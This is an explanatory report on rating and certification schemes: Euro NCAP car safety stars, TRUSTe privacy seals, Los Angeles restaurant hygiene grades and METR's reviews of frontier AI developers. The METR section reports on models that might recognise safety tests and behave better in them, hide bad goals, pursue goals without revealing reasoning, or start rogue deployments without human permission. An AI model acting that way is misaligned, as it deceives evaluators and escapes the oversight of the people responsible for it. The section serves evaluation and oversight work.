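Carmakers put less effort into protecting pedestrians than occupants when Euro NCAP rated the two separately. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined its ratings into one, so a car with poor pedestrian protection could no longer advertise five stars for occupant protection alone. Pedestrian scores then rose, and carmakers introduced softer bumpers and bonnets that lift on impact. The new rating was not the only cause, because Euro NCAP had also made its pedestrian targets easier to reach, and the EU adopted a regulation on pedestrian safety that same year.

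### Stars and injuries on the road

A crash test shows what happens to dummies in a few set collisions. Researchers have compared star ratings with accident records to find out whether the ratings predict injuries to people. Simple injury counts would mislead, because some cars attract faster drivers or cover more miles. Researchers therefore look at crashes between two cars, in which both drivers experience the same collision.

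In its basic form, the method sorts these crashes into three groups. Let *a* be the number in which both drivers were hurt, *b* the number in which only the driver of the car under study was hurt, and *c* the number in which only the other driver was. The relative risk is then:

(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *c*)

Suppose the three numbers are 100, 110 and 200. The relative risk is 210/300, or 0.7, so drivers of the car under study were 30 per cent less likely to be hurt than the drivers they collided with. Researchers also have to adjust for weight, because the lighter car in a collision changes speed more sharply.

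In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) used paired comparisons of this kind. Counting severe and fatal injuries, they found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference for minor injuries, and warned that the link between star ratings and injury risk might be weaker for individual models than for groups of cars.

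An earlier paper, *Comparison of EURO NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2001), found that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12 per cent per star. If that effect compounds, the risk is about a third lower in a four-star car than in a one-star car. The risk of death or long-term disability fell by 7 per cent per star, and the risk of any injury showed no link to the stars. Later work with Swedish police and insurance records found a lower risk of injury in five-star cars than in two-star cars in every comparison.

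The pedestrian scores also have some support. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite German records from 2009 to 2011, in which 0.58 per cent of injured pedestrians died when hit by a car with 5 points for pedestrian protection, compared with 0.37 per cent for a car with 22 points. The share with serious injuries was 27.4 per cent at 5 points and 22.9 per cent at 22 points. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues studied Swedish crashes from 2003 to 2010 in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*. Cars with medium scores caused fewer lasting injuries than cars with low scores, and the difference was larger for worse injuries. The difference appeared only where the speed limit was 50 kilometres per hour or less, and there were too few cases to study cars with high scores.

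Many of these researchers had ties to Euro NCAP. Lie, for example, worked for the Swedish road administration, one of its founding members. But the German and Swedish results are similar, and researchers who wanted to make the stars look good would probably not have reported that the ratings did not predict minor injuries.

The evidence also mostly concerns protection in a crash, which is only one of the four stages in the 2026 rating. A separate study of five European countries and Australia found 38 per cent fewer rear-end crashes among cars with low-speed automatic braking. Cars rated under the 2026 rules have not been on the road long enough for anyone to test the new rating as a whole. Stars can be compared only within a size class, so a small five-star car may protect its driver less well than a large four-star one if the two collide.

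A link between stars and injuries also doesn't show how many lives Euro NCAP has saved. The AA credits it with helping to save more than 78,000. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward credits the compulsory crash tests that the EU introduced in October 1998 with halving car occupant deaths. Cars changed in response to both Euro NCAP and the compulsory tests at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects.

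### Buyers, fleets and manufacturers

The evidence that car buyers use the stars is much weaker. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports several million website visitors a year and claims that its results shape consumer choice, but it does not show that any of them bought a different car. Van Ratingen and colleagues describe effects on equipment, engineering and injuries but do not measure what buyers chose. The Rover 100 is still the usual example, but for the reasons above it is weak evidence.

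Euro NCAP rounds each stage score down, so 79.9 per cent counts as 79, and a car can miss a star by a very small margin. Researchers could probably get better evidence by comparing the later sales of many models that narrowly gained or missed a star. These models would be almost equally safe, so a consistent gap in sales would suggest that buyers were responding to the stars themselves.

Manufacturers' responses are easier to see. Euro NCAP tested 41 cars in 2024 and 108 in 2025, and it attributes the increase partly to the announcement of stricter rules for 2026. Manufacturers apparently hurried to get ratings under the old rules. They also repair faults that the tests reveal. When a seat latch failed in a test of the MG 3, MG redesigned the part and took action on cars it had already sold. Euro NCAP lets a manufacturer fix a fault and repeat a test only if the manufacturer also updates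 the cars already sold.

Companies that buy cars in bulk may matter more than private buyers. Euro NCAP advises them to choose five-star cars with ratings no more than three years old, and a fleet manager who adopts this rule can rule out a model for hundreds of purchases at once. Press coverage matters too, and Van Ratingen and colleagues report that the manufacturers' attacks in 1997 increased media interest in the first results.

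The stars could therefore make cars safer even if few private buyers look at them, as long as manufacturers fear bad publicity and lost fleet orders. People who never check a rating would still benefit, because they buy the same improved cars.

### Keeping the rating informative

Buyers learn little from a rating once nearly every product gets the top score. By 2007 so many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the press was losing interest. This was happening again by 2025. Of the 166 cars tested under the rules introduced in 2023, 71 per cent got five stars and only seven got fewer than four.

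Euro NCAP revises its requirements every three years while keeping five stars as the maximum. The 2026 rules also become stricter within the three-year period. To get five stars in 2027, a car will need at least 70 per cent in the Safe Driving stage and 80 per cent in the Crash Avoidance stage. From 2028, it will need at least 80 per cent in every stage. Nine of the ten cars in the November 2026 results got five stars. With the same scores, only the Mercedes-Benz GLE and the BMW X5 would get five in 2027, and none would in 2028.

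A five-star rating therefore means little without its date, and ratings expire. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which Euro NCAP awarded it and for the next two periods, so a car rated in 2026 can keep its stars until the end of 2034. Euro NCAP's advice to buyers gives a simpler figure of six years.

Manufacturers must also confirm every year that the car's hardware and software have not changed, or that any changes would not have lowered its scores. If they do not confirm this, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings Protocol* (2016) describes earlier ratings as a "snapshot" with little or no follow-up.

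Euro NCAP also publishes the scores for each stage, which can show differences between cars with the same number of stars. In the November results, the Škoda Peaq had the highest Crash Protection score, at 94 per cent, but the GLE scored nine points higher than the Peaq for avoiding a crash. Many buyers may never see these figures. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* says its website is one of only a few motoring sites that publish more than the stars.

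### Criticisms of the stars

Manufacturers know the tests in advance and can design cars to pass them. In the frontal crash test, for example, the dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers made those areas safe and often left hard structures elsewhere, although people's knees can hit almost any part within reach. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole dashboard and deducting points for hazards.

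Driver-assistance systems are easier to tune for a test. A Euro NCAP official admitted to Auto Express that there is a "formula" for a five-star result and that everyone in the business knows about it. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has reserved the right to vary the test scenarios to see whether a system can handle small changes. It also checks some systems on public roads. The BMW X5 identified the correct speed limit in 91 per cent of cases on drives through Spain, Italy and France.

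Designing for the test does less harm with crash tests than it did with Volkswagen's diesels. A car body that is stronger in the laboratory is also stronger on the road, and its strength can't be switched off after the test. Braking software could in principle detect a test track, so varied scenarios and road checks matter more as a larger share of the points depends on software.

Critics also say the tested car may be better equipped than the one a customer buys. Euro NCAP used to test the best-selling version of each model, and manufacturers sold versions with less safety equipment in parts of central, eastern and south-eastern Europe. In 2007 it began requiring the equipment it tested to be standard across the EU, and by 2012 it allowed no exceptions. Van Ratingen and colleagues credit this policy with spreading head airbags and stability control to markets where the law did not require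 them.

Double ratings like the Raval's partly bring the problem back, because some customers will buy the four-star version. Euro NCAP prefers standard equipment but accepts optional packs as a compromise that keeps cars affordable. The manufacturer must promise that on average at least half the cars it sells will have the pack, and must show the lower rating in most of its advertising. If too few cars have the pack, Euro NCAP bars the manufacturer from future double ratings.

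The cost of testing is also a problem, especially for models that sell in small numbers. Euro NCAP reduces it by applying one rating to several versions of a car, sometimes based on the manufacturer's own data, and by reusing some results from its Australasian counterpart. When Euro NCAP relies on the manufacturer's data, the rating is partly a first-party check, although Euro NCAP compares the data with its official tests and can ask for more.

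### What a similar rating for AI would need

An AI rating would need to measure a harm that outsiders can count. Euro NCAP's stars predict severe injuries but not minor ones, and researchers could discover this only because police and insurers record how badly people are hurt. "Safety" is too broad to count this way, but a rating of medical chatbots could measure how often they tell people with urgent symptoms to wait.

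The designers of a similar rating for AI would have to check its scores against what happens to users. For cars, accident records include the model and the injury. For AI, somebody would have to record serious harms, the version of the system involved and how many people were using it, since a popular product can appear in more reports even if it is safer. Crash researchers avoid part of this problem by comparing two cars in the same collision. A hospital could similarly assign comparable patients at random to two AI systems and compare how they fare. Until someone checks the scores against such outcomes, a higher score would show only that a product does better on the test.

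Testers would also have to test the same product that customers get. They could open ordinary accounts without telling the developer and compare the answers with those of the model submitted for rating. Euro NCAP records the software version of each car it tests and asks about changes once a year, but an AI rating would need to apply to a single version and lapse after any important update. A penalty like the one for prototype parts would discourage developers from submitting a special version, as Meta did for LMArena's ranking.

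## Website privacy seals and restaurant hygiene grades

Buyers can look up the scores behind Euro NCAP's stars, but many public marks are only a logo or a single letter, and the people who see them rarely know how much checking took place. Two American schemes of this kind had very different results. Websites that displayed a privacy seal sold by TRUSTe were, on average, less trustworthy than sites without it. Los Angeles required restaurants to display hygiene grades, and customers responded to them, although later research has undermined a famous finding that the grades also prevented illness.

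### A privacy seal for a fee

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. Websites paid it up to $7,999 a year to display its seal, often on the pages where visitors registered or paid.

There was a good case for such a seal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes privacy promises in its advice to businesses as "credence claims", which customers cannot check for themselves. For example, a visitor cannot see whether a website sells email addresses. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

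Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that TRUSTe did little to check the websites that carried its seal. The company relied mainly on websites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. Some of its rules repeated existing duties, such as the legal requirement to let people unsubscribe from marketing emails. TRUSTe reported revoking only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none had led it to order a change, audit a site in person or revoke a seal. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certificates.

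To find out whether certified sites deserved more trust, Edelman needed a measure that did not come from TRUSTe, so he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs each site offered and scan them for spyware. Edelman compared the results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular websites.

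| SiteAdvisor's result | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Not trustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share not trustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for how popular the sites were and whether they were commercial. Certified sites might also have failed more often because they were more complex and gave the software more to test, so he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Among those, the link between certification and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

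Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more important limitation is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover. A test address given to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have followed the rules. The comparison shows that visitors were wrong to treat the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, as many seem to have done, but it does not prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard.

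TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It called its process rigorous and said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that all successful applicants had to make changes first.

### Why unsound firms want seals

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants to attract. For example, people who expect to fall ill have more reason to buy health insurance. A well-known and honest firm may gain little from a seal because customers already trust it. An untrustworthy firm has fewer ways to win trust, so it gains most from a seal that is easy to get.

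A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose half of 1,000 firms are sound, and a certifier passes 95 per cent of the sound firms that apply and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. If every firm applies, 475 sound firms and 150 unsound ones get the seal, so 76 per cent of certified firms are sound. The table shows how this share changes when different firms apply or the certifier becomes stricter.

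| Who applies | Unsound applicants that pass | Sound firms certified | Unsound firms certified | Chance that a certified firm is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 30% | 475 | 150 | 76% |
| 20% of sound firms, 60% of unsound firms | 30% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| All firms | 5% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% of sound firms, 60% of unsound firms | 5% | 95 | 15 | 86% |

In the second row, the seal is almost worthless, because a buyer who picked a firm at random would already have a 50 per cent chance of finding a sound one. The certifier passes sound applicants about three times as often as unsound ones, but unsound firms are three times as likely to apply, so the two effects nearly cancel. The last row shows that a stricter certifier can overcome most of this problem.

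Edelman argues that a seal is evidence of a sound firm only if sound firms are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. In his data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones.

The example also shows why TRUSTe's 12 per cent rejection rate is a weak defence. In the second row, the certifier rejects 215 of its 400 applicants, yet its seal is nearly useless. To judge a voluntary seal for a website or an AI product, a buyer needs to know how many unsound applicants the certifier approves. A certifier could measure this by submitting some applications with known faults, much as Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model to test its investigators.

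Edelman suggests that users kept trusting TRUSTe's seal, and firms kept paying for it, because many users were slow to learn that it was unreliable or never did. Trusted companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and less reputable sites could then benefit from the good impression users had of it. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of certified sites in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main comparison, because Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

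### The missed yearly checks

TRUSTe promised to recertify every site each year. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement over its allegation that in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013 the company had not done so. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let websites keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check. It also had to stop misrepresenting its certification process and to report more about its work on children's privacy. The case concerned TRUSTe's claims about itself, not whether the certified websites had treated their users' data properly, so a certifier with weak rules could have avoided these charges by carrying out its checks on time.

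### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. The county voted a month later to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

County inspectors already visited each restaurant about twice a year, usually at random. A restaurant started with 100 points and lost points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. If the score was below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter. The county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem, such as an infestation.

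Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory, and some took months to do so. Until then, restaurants in those cities received a card but did not have to show it.

The best-known study of the cards, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of restaurants' sales and with hospital admissions. Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but much of the rise came from a change in the scoring method in July 1997. After adjusting for that change and a smaller one in 1998, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent.

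Customers also responded to the grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A (about $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. This is stronger evidence that buyers use a public mark than anyone has produced for Euro NCAP's stars.

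### The dispute over illness

Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators often cited the health result when arguing for it.

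Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader relied on that result to plan their own trial in Seattle, then re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities.

The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California, which investigators traced mainly to eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked in about 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began, and cases then fell across the region as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, but its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so including it in the comparison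 made the fall in Los Angeles look unusual.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which checks for an effect where there should be none. They applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998, and found a reduction about as large as the one in Los Angeles. The model also wrongly assumed that food-borne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect of the grades was close to zero.

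In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion but narrowed it. Admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and Northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have had benefits outside the county.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that grading was unlikely to have had such a wide effect. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and hospital admissions had been falling there since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, admissions in the model fell by the same amount across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

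The critics' case is stronger. Jin and Leslie's explanation requires a local rule to have worked almost immediately in counties it did not cover, while the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography. But Ho and colleagues have not ruled out that the grades prevented some illness, because their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a fall of about 10 per cent.

Later evidence does not settle the question. Food Safety Magazine describes a 2020 survey in which inspection agencies that displayed results at restaurants reported 55 per cent fewer outbreaks than agencies that published them only online. But fewer than one in five of the agencies contacted took part, and those that display results may also differ from the rest in other respects. Some advocates still rely on the disputed research. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, for example, cites a 13.1 per cent fall in hospital admissions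 in Los Angeles, a figure from Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005). Ho and colleagues found that this study also failed to account for the outbreak.

### Too many A grades

When the Los Angeles programme began, 58 per cent of restaurants got an A. By 2003 the share was 83 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous.

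Jin and Leslie found signs of lenient grading. Before the grade cards, inspection scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants were aiming for 90 and stopping there.

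The auditors' readings in Gujarat similarly bunched just inside the pollution limit. Factories there chose and paid their auditors, whereas the Los Angeles inspectors worked for the county. Even without that financial conflict of interest, an inspector may be lenient because they don't want a restaurant to lose customers over a single point.

The spike matters more now that the health result is in doubt. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in hospital admissions to argue that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors had not simply changed their marking. Without that result, the higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The revenue figures still show that restaurants had a good reason to improve, but not how many did.

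Letter grades create this problem partly because they leave out most of the information in the score. A restaurant that scores 90 displays the same letter as one that scores 99, but moving from 89 to 90 earns a better letter, which can be worth thousands of dollars. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, points out that displaying the number would give people less reason to manipulate scores near the cut-offs. Los Angeles kept its letters but planned a new scoring system for 2017, with more details online, according to LAist's *LA restaurants' health inspection grade curve is about to end*.

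Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found widespread inflation of restaurant hygiene grades in San Diego. He considered New York's grades unreliable because inspectors differed so much in their scoring.

### Voluntary seals and compulsory grades

Only successful applicants displayed TRUSTe's seal. Fewer than two in every 1,000 popular websites had one, so when a site had no seal, visitors could not tell whether it had failed TRUSTe's checks or had never applied. In Los Angeles, by contrast, restaurants had to display even poor hygiene grades in their windows.

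Display was optional in the cities that delayed the Los Angeles rule. Revenue there rose by 3.3 per cent at restaurants with an A, but restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had led customers to think display was compulsory everywhere. Customers who saw no card may have assumed that inspectors had not yet visited. Inspection scores in these cities still rose by 3.25 points, perhaps because restaurants expected the rule to apply to them soon.

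Even good restaurants do not always volunteer their results. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced optional grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants agreed to post the grade online after only 58 per cent of inspections. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it. The researchers think these restaurants were showing that they did not need a grade to attract customers. If sound firms decline seals in the same way, adverse selection becomes worse.

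A bad result also had quicker consequences in Los Angeles than at TRUSTe. Each inspection produced a new card, so a restaurant lost its A as soon as it scored below 90. An owner who fixed the problem could pay $161 for another inspection, at most once a year. A website normally kept its seal unless TRUSTe revoked it. TRUSTe seldom did so, and it had missed many of the yearly checks that might have given it a reason to.

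A voluntary seal can still be useful if someone checks the applicants properly. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, required websites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a private business association, and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman found that three of its 287 certified sites, about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy. At the general rate of 2.5 per cent, there would have been about seven. Chance could explain the difference, but there was no clear sign that the seal attracted worse sites.

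However, BBBOnLine's checks were slow. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman studied it, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Strict inspection did not reduce participation among Los Angeles restaurants, because they could not avoid it by declining to apply.

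## METR's reviews of frontier AI developers

METR, the non-profit evaluator, usually states in its published reviews what the company disclosed and who could change the text. Visitors to a website with TRUSTe's seal had no way to learn either. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR went from commenting on a report Anthropic had written to investigating the company from the inside for eleven weeks.

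### Kinds of access

An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds something that ordinary customers do not get, such as the model's full written reasoning or a version without some of its safeguards. With white-box access, the evaluator can also study the calculations inside the model and perhaps retrain it to see what else it can do. Even with full access to the model, an evaluator needs documents, internal data and interviews with staff to learn how employees use it and how well the company protects it from theft.

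METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, before its release (METR, 2026). It could use the model and see its reasoning for ten business days, and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

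### Checking Anthropic's own reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might commit sabotage by acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the report, Anthropic wanted practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The company published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

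METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic disclosed to METR: the full report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier safety tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. It asked, for example, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

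Anthropic chose what to redact from the public version of its report and asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed them, and whether the redacted text affected any disagreement between the two organisations. It found the redactions reasonable. But some of the redacted text had helped persuade METR that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, so METR recommended that Anthropic summarise that text. Anthropic then added a description of the evidence it had shared.

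METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning that would reveal it. METR thought this unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR says the numbers fell because Anthropic corrected many of the problems before publication and answered other points in conversation. In 2026 METR made such changes easier to follow by publishing two reviews each time, one of the report it first received and one of Anthropic's revised version.

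The next review concerned the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received the first version of Anthropic's report on 11 February 2026 and a revised one on 3 March, and published its reviews on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic shared the full text and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions, although it thought the company could have published part of one passage with little downside.

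METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found the argument for it weaker than Anthropic did. The model might have recognised some of the safety tests and behaved better in them. Anthropic's main evidence that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous was a small survey of its employees, which METR did not trust to detect a worrying new ability. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company.

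The May 2026 review was the harshest. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that AI could take over research and speed it up faster than people can manage. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, but METR found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic's survey of employees was too small, its questions were too coarse, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research considerably before it could do all of it.

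Much of the evidence behind the section was private, including the survey itself and Anthropic's internal measures of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic should have published more.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since found that the model could not do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR also said it would have been less confident in its March conclusion if customers had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators have no such evidence for a model that is unreleased or that only the company's employees use.

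### One exercise with four companies

METR designed its next project itself, a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies agreed to take part. METR assessed them between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the results in May.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also told METR privately how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information could be published, and then wrote a single public report.

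METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to prevent within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

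The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections. They could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved information for publication. The report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

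### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

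Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company gave up the right to block publication, but could still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

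The change was considerable, because Anthropic had until then kept a veto over some of METR's work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October under the older terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have blocked or cut any part of their text. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

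METR published its most detailed investigation on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, it had measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work, with about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

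METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence came from an index that combines benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

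The public cannot check the most important part of METR's argument. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the categories Anthropic announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

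METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers from this that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement of which one is right.

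On the same day, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report, having read both the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

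METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not say that METR's review had changed its mind.

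Anthropic's public statement in August was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97. An evaluator who saw only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about it.

### Keeping secrets while proving a claim

Developers have three main reasons to withhold information from outsiders. Someone who stole a model could use it without the developer's safeguards, criminals could use a detailed account of a model's weaknesses, and competitors could learn how the company trains its models. Anthropic gives the risks from criminals and competitors as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

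The commercial and safety reasons for the November redaction are hard to separate. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds up every developer could increase the danger. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider who has not seen the redacted text cannot tell which reason mattered more.

Secrets shared with an evaluator can also be stolen from the evaluator. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds confidential material from several competing developers would be an obvious target for spies as well as ordinary criminals.

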